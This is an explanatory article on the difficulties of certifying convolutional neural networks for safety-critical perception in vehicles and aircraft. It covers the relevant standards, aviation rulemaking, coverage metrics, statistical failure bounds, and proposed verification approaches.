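# Convolutional neural networks in safety-critical perception: why they are hard to certify, and the architectures proposed to make them more dependable

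## How a convolutional network works and what certification requires

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that classifies images by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer measures how strongly certain small patterns occur in the output of the layer before. An optimisation procedure called training derives these patterns from images that people have labelled, so engineers do not write them. Cars use such networks to find pedestrians and read traffic signs. For aviation, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists camera-based uses such as detecting other aircraft, guiding landings and finding debris on runways.

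A missed object in any of these uses can kill someone, so the maker of the system needs certification, a formal finding by an authority or assessor that the system meets the applicable safety requirements. The maker usually seeks it with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Convolutional networks are hard to certify this way. They perform well on average, but that does not establish what a certifier wants, which is dependability, the ability of a system to deliver its service as and when required. Researchers have proposed many altered architectures to make the networks more dependable. The difficulty begins with how a network computes its answer and where the numbers it uses come from.

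### One image, layer by layer

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A picture 640 pixels wide and 480 high has 307,200 of them, and a colour picture has three such grids. The first layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position the program multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For a 3×3 filter *w*, an image *x* and a constant *b* (the bias), the output at row *i* and column *j* is

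```
y(i, j) = b + sum over u, v = 0, 1, 2 of  w(u, v) · x(i+u, j+v)
```

Strictly speaking, this operation is cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first. Training sets the filter's weights, so the flip makes no difference, and the operation is still called convolution.

For example, the image below is bright at its left edge, dark in the middle and bright again on the right. The filter subtracts the left column of each 3×3 window from its right column.

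```
image              filter
5 1 1 1 5 5        -1 0 1
5 1 1 1 5 5        -1 0 1
5 1 1 1 5 5        -1 0 1
5 1 1 1 5 5
```

With the filter in the top left corner, each row of the window holds 5, 1, 1 and contributes −5 + 0 + 1 = −4, so the three rows together give −12. One step to the right every row holds 1, 1, 1 and the sum is 0. At the next position the rows hold 1, 1, 5, which gives 4 each and 12 in all, and the last position (1, 5, 5) gives 12 again. One row down, everything repeats. With a bias of zero the output is

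```
-12  0  12  12
-12  0  12  12
```

This filter is an edge detector. Its output is large and positive where the image goes from dark to bright, and large and negative where it goes from bright to dark.

The filter applies the same nine weights at every position in the image. It therefore needs only those weights and a bias, whereas connecting each of 307,200 pixels separately to each of 307,200 outputs would take about 94 billion weights. This design assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the image is worth detecting in another. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters and produces one output grid for each.

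The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Both rows of the example become 0, 0, 12, 12. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, and adding layers would gain nothing.

The network then downsamples. Max pooling, the most common textbook method, keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block, which reduces the example to two numbers, 0 and 12. The result still shows that the right half contains a dark-to-bright edge, but not the edge's exact position. Some networks instead downsample by moving the filter two pixels at a time. With either method, coarse sampling can corrupt fine patterns, an effect called aliasing. Downsampling also widens the area of the image that later layers draw on. Each output of a 3×3 filter in the next layer depends on an 8×8 patch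 of the original image, and a few layers later a single number may depend on most of the picture. This lets later layers combine edges into corners, and corners into something like a wheel or a limb.

The last layer combines the values from the earlier layers into one score per class. Suppose the scores are 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "empty road". The softmax function turns them into shares by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the total is 11.11, and the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares always add up to one, even if the photograph shows something outside the three classes, such as a cow.

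Perception networks in vehicles usually do more than pick one class for a whole image. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the car supplier Bosch, lists object detection and semantic segmentation as typical tasks. In object detection, the network outputs a box around each object. In semantic segmentation, it outputs a class for every pixel. Networks for both tasks use the same components as those that classify whole images.

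### How training sets the weights

At the start the weights are random, so the shares are useless. Developers feed in a labelled image and compute a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's share, which grows as that share shrinks. If the image above does show a pedestrian, the pedestrian share of about 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.41. If the road is empty, the loss is about 2.41.

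For softmax with this loss, the derivative with respect to each score is that class's share, minus one for the correct class. With "pedestrian" correct, the three derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so the pedestrian score should rise and the others should fall to reduce the loss. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output to the input, to calculate a derivative for every weight in the network. The program then moves each weight a small step against its derivative. It repeats this process over small random batches of images, often for millions of steps, until the average loss stops improving. In the statistical terms that Willers and colleagues use, training searches for the weights under which the labels in the data set are most probable. Developers then freeze the weights and measure the network on test images not used in training.

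A convolutional network is trained to detect pedestrians without being given a definition of one. This is useful because, as Willers and colleagues point out, no one could write a rule that covers pedestrians in all their varieties. It also makes the network hard to certify, because the network learns correlations between pixels and labels and stores them as perhaps tens of millions of numbers, chosen to make the average error on the training examples small.

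### What a certifier asks of conventional software

For a car's automatic emergency braking, written in ordinary code, safety work begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list how the function could fail in traffic. The car might fail to brake for a person ahead, or brake hard on a motorway for no reason. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers grade each hazardous event for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver could still avert the harm). These grades determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Only the worst grade on all three scales gives D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

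An assurance level is a grade of rigour that rises with the harm a failure could do. Aviation uses Design Assurance Levels (DALs), which range from DAL A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to DAL E, where it would have no effect on safety.

The level determines how much evidence the developers must produce. For aircraft software, DO-178C, the standard that US and European authorities accept, lists the evidence required. Developers write requirements, refine them, write code, and link the code to the requirements, so that an assessor can trace any requirement to the lines that implement it and any line to the requirement it implements. They also derive tests from the requirements. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data to confirm that the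 system stays safe under these conditions.

Structural coverage analysis then checks the tests by recording which parts of the code they executed. At DAL A, B and C, the tests must execute every statement. At DAL A and B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At DAL A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For "brake if an object is ahead and the speed exceeds 10 km/h", this requires one pair of tests that differ only in whether an object is ahead and another pair that differ only in whether the speed exceeds 10 km/h. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

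All of this gives the certifier a chain of documents from a hazard down to a line of code, and a person can inspect every link, though it doesn't prove that the software is correct. With a trained network, the chain breaks in the middle. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, three firms that would like to sell such systems. Their paper, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, states that no one can interpret the weights, so no one can trace a requirement to them, and that a single test case can achieve full structural coverage of a neural network.

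### Broken parts, wrong designs and inadequate functions

Emergency braking can fail to stop for a pedestrian for quite different reasons, and the standards divide along those lines.

ISO 26262 covers both random hardware faults and systematic faults. A random hardware fault occurs when, for example, a particle of radiation flips a bit in the processor's memory. Engineers can estimate how often such faults occur and guard against them with error-correcting memory or a duplicate processor. A systematic fault occurs when, for example, a programmer confuses metres with feet. The mistake is present in every car of the series from the first day, and a duplicate processor running the same program would repeat it, so engineers guard against systematic faults through disciplined development.

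A network can miss a pedestrian under an umbrella in heavy rain even when the chips are sound and the code reproduces the trained network exactly. Willers and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 does not cover such failures, in which everything works as designed. These failures fall under ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In its terms, the network has a functional insufficiency, the umbrella and the rain are the triggering event, and together they produce the wrong output. To argue safety under this standard, engineers must understand the system's limits and the conditions that expose them. Willers and colleagues think this is the hard part for deep learning, because people analyse a scene in terms of objects, light and weather, while the network's weaknesses lie in patterns of pixel values.

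| Document | Field | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Random hardware faults and systematic faults in electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Hazards from a function that works as designed but not well enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Safety of components that use AI |
| DO-178C | Aircraft | Development and verification of airborne software |

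ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, is the newest of these. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) calls it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. The specification lists weak robustness, generalisation and explainability as risks, and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing. The paper also states that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, although its own comparison describes ISO 21448 as covering insufficiencies of machine learning. It concludes that no set of existing standards fully covers the limitations of deep neural networks.

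In May 2026 the chip-design company Synopsys announced that it had obtained the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, after an evaluation by the assessor SGS TÜV Saar. The certificate did little to test the document on perception, because the product does not recognise anything. According to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026), it is a hardware block for MACsec, a technology that protects Ethernet traffic inside the vehicle. The block secures the data that pass between sensors and processors and keeps their timing predictable. An assessor can specify and test such a block in the conventional way, but cannot do the same for a pedestrian detector.

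### The aviation rules in late 2026

Aviation has gone further in writing down what evidence a learned component needs, but the documents are still drafts.

The central idea is learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that the data, the training and the trained model meet their requirements. Engineers draw conventional development as a V that runs down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side through increasingly large tests, each of which checks the requirement opposite it. EASA's guidance adds a second V for learning, making a W. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the version in the forthcoming industry standard, developers first set requirements for the machine-learning constituent, meaning the model or models together with the processing of their inputs and outputs. They then collect data, check its quality, divide it into training, validation and test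 sets, train the model, and verify both the data and the model against the requirements. That completes the first V. In the second, they turn the frozen model into software or hardware for the aircraft under the existing standards, and show that it keeps its performance when moved from the training computers to a much smaller processor.

Some of the steps are hard to carry out. One of EASA's objectives calls for quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning how far performance may drop on images outside the data set. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says its MLEAP research project provides practical methods for this and for judging whether data are complete and representative. EASA also concedes in the paper that a learned system's behaviour is hard to describe fully by handing requirements down from system to component, the method used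 in conventional development.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07 (a Notice of Proposed Amendment), on 10 November 2025. They contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA presents them as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people (AI Level 1) or cooperate with them (AI Level 2). These levels describe how work is divided between human and machine and are unrelated to the DAL letters. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to particular fields such as aircraft design or air traffic control. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*,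 but had not published it by September.

Alongside the rules, EASA publishes concept papers that set out the evidence it expects from applicants in the meantime. It presented Issue 02, of March 2024, as a first usable set of objectives but not yet definitive guidance. EASA published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and calls it the last concept paper under its current roadmap (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, which is advanced automation where the human may be remote or absent. The comment period ended on 12 August.

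The industry standard, on which a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked since 2019, is late. It will provide guidance for machine learning and will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. At the end of October 2026, the working group's page, *WG-114* (EUROCAE), still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting volumes, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

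When the first edition appears, it will not cover the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it covers only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for A and B. EASA will at first also exclude learned components from those two levels and accept only those trained on the ground by supervised learning. A camera system that lands an aircraft without a pilot to check it would presumably be excluded.

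The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual applications instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose this function because it is advisory and sits at DAL D. The FAA also thinks ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. This concern seems well founded. A careful process earned trust for conventional code partly because reviewers could also read the finished code, and they can't check a neural network by reading its weights.

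Approvals of networks that process camera images are harder to find. EASA's AI programme manager said an AI-based system for detecting air traffic might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's September account of its work lists guidance, rulemaking and research, but no approved product.

### Two catalogues of weaknesses

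In 2020, Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns that a safety case for a perception network would have to address. Most later discussion falls within their scope.

Several problems concern the data. The collected images may not match the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Even a camera mounted at a slightly different angle can cause a mismatch. A good match also worsens over time, because new vehicle models come onto the road after training ends. People draw most labels by hand, and their errors degrade the training and make the test results less reliable. Test images may also be too similar to the training images, as when nearly identical consecutive frames of a video are split between the two sets. Developers who keep returning to the same test set until the score is good enough have in effect trained on it.

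The network itself raises other concerns. Engineers cannot explain why it produced a given output, so methods such as fault-tree analysis are of little use. Its confidence values are unreliable, so the vehicle's other systems cannot safely use them to determine when to rely less on the camera. Noise, weather, small rotations and deliberately crafted patterns can also change its output.

The last two concerns are about evidence. First, dangerous situations are so rare that no feasible amount of driving would capture enough of them by chance, and engineers cannot easily stage them because a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be exceptional at the level of pixels. Second, the usual metrics count every error equally. Missing a pedestrian 500 metres away counts as much as missing one directly in front of the car, although at 30 km/h the distant miss hardly matters. Willers and colleagues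 conclude that such metrics make a network look worse than it is. The metrics can also make a network look better than it is if it makes few errors but those errors involve nearby objects.

Pavlitska and colleagues use a shorter list of five limitations. They assess each one using the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and the parallel analysis of deliberate threats from the automotive security standard ISO/SAE 21434. They study a camera-based perception module in a car with at least conditional automation.

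| Limitation | Hazard | Highest security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The car hits an object that the network missed in unfamiliar conditions | High |
| Efficiency | The output arrives too late to brake or steer | Medium |
| Explainability | Failure modes stay hidden because no one can debug the model | Medium |
| Plausibility | An impossible output, such as a false obstacle, triggers a wrong manoeuvre | Medium |
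| Robustness | A crafted input causes a crash or a missed detection | High |

They assign the worst controllability grade to every hazard except implausible outputs, where a driver might still regain control. These ratings are expert judgements about a generic module and are not based on measured failure rates, so they are more useful for ranking the problems than for estimating their size. Efficiency is the notable addition to the older list. An accurate network is still unsafe if it is slow, and several proposed remedies, such as running more than one network, make perception slower.

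Pavlitska and colleagues also separate limitations that come from "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, from those that come from "nature", the structure of the network itself. Better data and more careful work can often fix limitations of nurture, but those of nature are harder to remove. Some weaknesses may have both kinds of cause. For example, vulnerability to crafted inputs may come from poor training or from the geometry of the boundaries that a network draws between classes in a high-dimensional space. If geometry is the cause, the fix has to be a different architecture rather than more images.

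## Missing specifications and the limits of testing

Engineers cannot refine a requirement such as "report every pedestrian within 50 metres" into code the way they would for conventional software. They can code "brake if the speed exceeds 10 km/h" as a comparison between two numbers, but nobody knows how to write "pedestrian" as a condition on hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

It is hard to define a person in terms of pixel values. A coat can have any brightness, so no range of values identifies people. If a person moves one pixel to the left, many of the values in that part of the image change while the correct answer stays the same. Rules about shape can miss people who are in wheelchairs, under umbrellas or half hidden behind a van, and can wrongly include posters of people. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues,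 2021) points out that even a "lane" is hard to specify as thresholds on pixel intensity.

### The data set in place of a requirement

There are exceptions, such as collision-avoidance networks that replace a table of correct answers, but a camera network has no such table. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, formalise the problem by assuming a function *f* that returns the correct label for every image. Nobody can write *f* down, so developers collect its values by asking people to label images one at a time. A greyscale picture of 640×480 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take 256^307,200 forms, a number with about 740,000 digits. Most are meaningless speckle, but those a camera might record still far outnumber the images in any data set. The labelled data set therefore stands in for the requirement, and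 Zhao and colleagues call it at best an incomplete description of the problem.

Labels in the data set can also be inconsistent. Two people may label the same blurred figure differently, and no network can agree with both. Statisticians use the term Bayes error for the errors that even the best possible classifier would make for this reason. In a conventional project, an ambiguous requirement goes back to its author, but ambiguity in a data set is spread across individual images, and people have to look at them again to find it.

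No weight implements the pedestrian requirement in the way that a line of code implements the speed check. An assessor who wants to trace the requirement can start only from the training examples, and each example affects many weights. During training, a photograph of a cyclist and one of an empty road both adjust the same filter, and in operation the scores of all classes depend on that filter's output. Deleting one weight would slightly shift the scores for pedestrians, cyclists and roads alike.

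### Why covering the code proves little

Bezzecchi and colleagues' remark that one test can fully cover a network follows from the structure of its code. A convolution is a set of nested loops that multiply and add a fixed number of times, and the code branches only at the ReLU and at the comparisons in max pooling. One ordinary photograph produces thousands of positive and negative numbers, so it takes both branches. Because each decision contains a single condition, the photograph also meets the coverage requirement of DAL A, the strictest in aviation. Meeting that requirement doesn't show whether the network can detect pedestrians.

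Treating every neuron as its own branch leads to the opposite problem. A neuron here is a single number that a layer outputs, and a 56-layer convolutional network that classifies tiny photographs has 532,490 of them. If each can be on or off, there are up to 2^532,490 combinations, and no test suite could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. This measure distinguishes between test suites better than line coverage does. The 10,000 test images of a standard collection of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three different networks. However, the figure depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues measured 95% coverage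 of a 56-layer network with a threshold of zero, and 1.3% with a threshold of 0.75.

They then checked whether higher coverage finds more faults. They altered suites of 100 images with two standard attack algorithms, which search for small pixel changes that make a network err. They modified the attacks to also reward activating more neurons, and varied the settings to produce 2,095 suites for eight networks, two of which steer a car from camera images. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they correlated coverage with the share of altered images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 combinations showed a strong positive correlation, both for a digit classifier with no convolutional layers, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

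The negative correlations may overstate the case. The added reward competes with the attack, whose average success fell from 65% without the reward to 35% at its heaviest setting. Part of the effect may therefore come from the search procedure. The "defects" were also all successful attacks, which differ from the ordinary misses that endanger road users. Still, others had reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults earlier work credited to high coverage probably came from the adversarial search itself.

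Newer criteria have not settled the matter. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes a version of the DAL A criterion adapted to neurons, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists proposals up to 2024. One of the most ambitious, Neural Coverage (NLC, 2023), drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can reduce this coverage. For example, two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

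NLC avoids this by excluding any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the ±5 tests come first, the same four tests score 62.5 instead of 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a large photograph collection 20 times, the score for one convolutional network varied by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so no score shows that testing is complete. Kim and colleagues add that researchers have judged coverage criteria mainly on adversarial examples (images altered to fool a network), and that there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

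A better coverage formula probably would not fix this. Coverage works for ordinary code because a bug is in a particular part of the code, and a test that never runs that part cannot reveal it. A network's mistakes cannot be located this way, because the same filters may respond both to a pedestrian it detects and to one it misses, with the difference being in the sums the network computes.

### Three billion hours

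If inspection yields so little, the alternative is to treat the system as a sealed box and count failures. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
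```

So 10,000 images without an error support a claim that the error rate is at most 3 in 10,000. The same rule holds for hours of operation, with the failure rate per hour in place of *p*.

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
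| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A fleet of a hundred test vehicles could log the hours in the second row in about four months, but no fleet could log those in the last row before certification. A single failure during testing raises the required 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the developers respond by retraining the network, its weights change and, strictly speaking, the hours already logged no longer count.

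The 10^-9 figure applies to a function of the aircraft, which may use much more than one network. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) explain that ARP 4754, the aviation guideline for developing whole systems, sets an acceptable failure probability for each function according to how critical it is, for example 10^-9 per hour for flight control. A manufacturer can add a second channel beside the network, such as a radar or a simpler program, so that the function fails only when both channels fail. This makes the network's own target easier to meet, but Zhao and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine how much easier, because an input that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other.

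Video provides far fewer independent trials than images, because consecutive frames are so similar. A network that misses a grey coat against a grey wall in one frame will probably miss it in the next. At 30 frames per second, an hour of driving yields 108,000 images, and if the network gets them all right, 3/*n* gives an error rate below 0.003% per image. But if a pedestrian is always in view and each one stays for three seconds, those images show only 1,200 people, 90 times each. If each encounter counts as one trial, the bound is 3/1,200, or 0.25%, which is 90 times weaker. Encounters also reflect the danger better, since missing a pedestrian in one frame out of 90 rarely matters but missing them in all 90 can be fatal.

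Zhao and colleagues mention a belief that dependence between successive trials has a negligible effect when failures are rare, though they want it studied further. The belief seems reasonable for a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, which acts rarely. It is hard to accept for a perception network, where their example of a trial is a camera image, if the images come from one video.

### Bounds on error and representative data

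One reply is that developers know more about a network than a count of its failures, and can use it to calculate the generalisation bounds that EASA asks for. The simplest bound uses test images that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

```
true error ≤ measured error + sqrt( ln(1/α) / (2n) )
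```

With 10,000 test images and α = 0.05, the added term is 0.012, so a network that errs on 2% of the test images errs on at most 3.2% of all images from the same source. This bound is sound but far too weak on its own for a safety function.

A bound computed from the training images must account for the fact that training picked the weights to suit those images. The crudest version must hold for every network that training could have produced, so ln(1/α) becomes ln(*N*/α), where *N* is the number of possible networks. Ten million 32-bit weights allow 2^320,000,000 networks, so bringing the added term down to one percentage point would take about 1.1 trillion training images. Sharper bounds depend on how developers built and trained the network, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using them only as a source of initial confidence, which operation without failures then strengthens.

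Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for only a partial belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system never fails. The method puts the remaining 10% on whichever failure probability does the most damage to the conclusion. After *n* trials without a failure, the expected failure probability works out at no more than about 0.04/*n*. An expected value of 10^-9 then takes about 39 million trials. (An expected value is a weaker claim than a 95% bound, so the comparison with 3 billion flatters the method somewhat.)

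The reduction in testing comes from the assessor's belief, which is hard to justify for a camera network. Zhao and colleagues accept that the Bayes error is irreducible, so a network can at best be free of other errors. Few people would be 90% confident that a pedestrian detector meets that standard.

All these bounds also assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the network will process in operation. Developers therefore have to show that their data are representative, a problem that EASA's MLEAP project addresses. The number of combinations to cover grows quickly with the number of attributes used to describe each image. Ten attributes, such as weather, time of day and the pedestrian's posture, with five values each, give 9.8 million combinations. A million images would leave about 90% of these empty, even if no two images shared a combination. Because people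 choose the attributes, a data set can also be balanced on all ten and still lack a pattern of pixels that causes the network to fail.

### Carrying test results over to new conditions

Developers can relax the assumption that testing and operation share a single distribution if they know how the conditions differ. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) proposes reweighting old test results. Its example is a perception network tested in Palo Alto that will operate in Seattle. Developers can get the frequency of rain in each city from weather records, without driving in Seattle.

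They divide the possible scenarios into regions, measure the success rate in each, and weight it by how often the region will occur in operation:

```
D ≈ sum over regions r of  p(r) · (successes in r / tests in r)
```

Suppose a network succeeds in 98% of dry scenarios and 90% of wet ones. If a tenth of the test scenarios are wet, its test score is 97.2%. For a city where four tenths are wet, the formula predicts 94.8%. O'Brien and colleagues call this predicted success rate, *D*, the machine-learning dependability. In the same way, they calculate the rate of task failures, where the system does not finish its job but hurts nobody, and the rate of harmful failures. The three rates add up to one. Separating the two kinds of failure is useful in itself, because a plain accuracy figure counts a robot that stops too early the same as one that hits something.

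They tried the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without touching an obstacle that crosses its path. Three numbers describe each scenario: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. A small two-layer network, trained by trial and error with rewards and penalties, moved the robot five inches forward or back each second. In 100,000 random scenarios, it succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and collided in 5.47%. The researchers divided the scenarios into 1,000 regions and predicted the results for four new sets of conditions, some of them much more dangerous. They then ran 100,000 simulations of each set, and every prediction came within 2% of the observed result.

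The tests also showed the conditions under which the robot failed. It ran out of time only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or less, because it had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass. It collided only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added a rule, which they call a safety function, that caps the goal distance given to the network at half an inch below that limit. The robot could still travel further, and a run still counted as a success only if it reached the original goal. In 100,000 new scenarios, the rate of harmful failures fell to 0.007%, or about 7 collisions compared with some 5,470 before. The success rate rose to 95.19%, which surprised the researchers. With the capped goal, the robot waited for the obstacle before it moved as far forward as it could.

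The result holds for a small problem, but little of it transfers to images. The method needs numbers that fully determine the outcome of a scenario. O'Brien and colleagues say that images do not meet this condition, since many different pixel grids can show "a tree in the rain", and they leave perception to future work. The safety function also depended on a clear limit in a quantity that an engineer could read and cap. A pedestrian detector receives pixels, and its failures are unlikely to start at a specific value of any such quantity.

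The 3/*n* rule also applies within each region. With 100,000 tests in 1,000 regions, each region holds about 100. If none of them fails, the failure rate in that region could still be 3%. Reweighting applies existing test results to a new setting, but it cannot provide information about rare failures that never occurred in the tests. Even the improved robot, at 7 collisions in 100,000 runs of up to 100 seconds, would collide about once in 400 hours of continuous operation.

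### Certifying by random sampling

Levy and Perl argue that the missing specification is an acceptable failure rate, which laws such as the European Union's AI Act don't state even though they require developers to keep risk acceptable. In their scheme, an authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. The developer then has to show by sampling, which requires no access to the network's weights, that the network stays within the limit.

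To use the sampling tools RoMA and its extension gRoMA, the tester picks images that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly disturbed copies of each, and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class for each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tester fits the curve and calculates the probability that the confidence in a wrong class would cross a set threshold. Averaging these probabilities over the images gives a score for the whole category, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. RoMA was tested on collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact count. Its estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes.

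An error of 1% is fine for comparing networks, but it is ten million times larger than 10^-9. Levy and Perl nevertheless apply the scheme to an automatic braking system with a target of 10^-9 and 99% confidence. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance. The inequality gives about 2×10^18 samples, which would take some 70,000 years to test at a million images per second. It requires so many because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare.

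Relying on the fitted curve is a risky shortcut. On a normal distribution, a probability of 10^-9 lies six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand samples rarely extend beyond four, so testing them for normality checks the middle of the curve, not the tail on which the claim depends. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and that the guarantee fails if the values are not normal.

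The method samples only images that the network classifies correctly, so it estimates how often noise turns a right answer into a wrong one. It does not count pedestrians whom the network misses in clear conditions. The braking example also compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour. At 30 images a second, 10^-9 per image would be about 10^-4 per hour if the errors were independent. The paper presents the example as a proof of concept, without measured results. Its point about the law is stronger than its certificate, because when a regulator publicly specifies a failure rate, developers have a claim that a test can refute.

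### Putting the requirement on the whole vehicle

Hsieh and colleagues specify a requirement for the vehicle rather than for the network. Nobody can define a lane in pixels, but it is easy to write that the car must stay in its lane. For a straight lane of width *W* along the x-axis, the car's distance *y* from the centre must never exceed *W*/2.

The researchers' car uses LaneNet, a convolutional network that finds lane markings in a camera image. Further processing uses the markings to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. A short conventional program calculates the steering angle from these two numbers. The researchers ask how inaccurate the numbers can be before the steering program makes a mistake that matters.

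To answer this, they divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell, they collect at least 300 simulated images and fit a linear formula that predicts the network's estimate from the true values. The formula captures consistent biases, such as a tendency to place the car too far left. An optimisation program then searches for the largest circle around the predicted value in which every estimate is safe, meaning that the car's tracking error, a combined measure of its distance and angle, does not grow in the next step. The formulas and circles form an abstraction, a simple stand-in for the camera and the network. CBMC, a tool that checks C code against stated conditions, confirmed that the steering program and a model of the car meet the requirement whenever the estimates stay inside the circles.

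This proof covers the stand-in. Formal verification (proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set) can't show that the real network behaves like it, because no one can describe mathematically how light, road surface and markings produce an image. Hsieh and colleagues instead measure how closely the two match. With the finest division, into 160 cells, the network's outputs fell inside the circle more than 90% of the time in several cells. The match improved when they tested only on two-lane roads. It was poor near the lane centre, where the tracking error is almost zero and any misreading increases it. They consider this harmless because the car is already where it should be. Tests on a robot that drives between rows of corn gave similar results.

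A 90% match falls far short of a safety case, because the proof does not cover the other 10% of reports, though these need not lead to a crash. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the figure as a probability of safety, because their test images sample all positions evenly and real driving does not. The roads were straight and the images came from a simulator. The approach still seems the most useful of the replies. It replaces a requirement that nobody can write with a tolerance on two numbers, which an engineer can trace to a hazard and test cell by cell. It also shows where the network's errors are too large for the steering program to handle, so the developers know where to collect more data or restrict the operating conditions.

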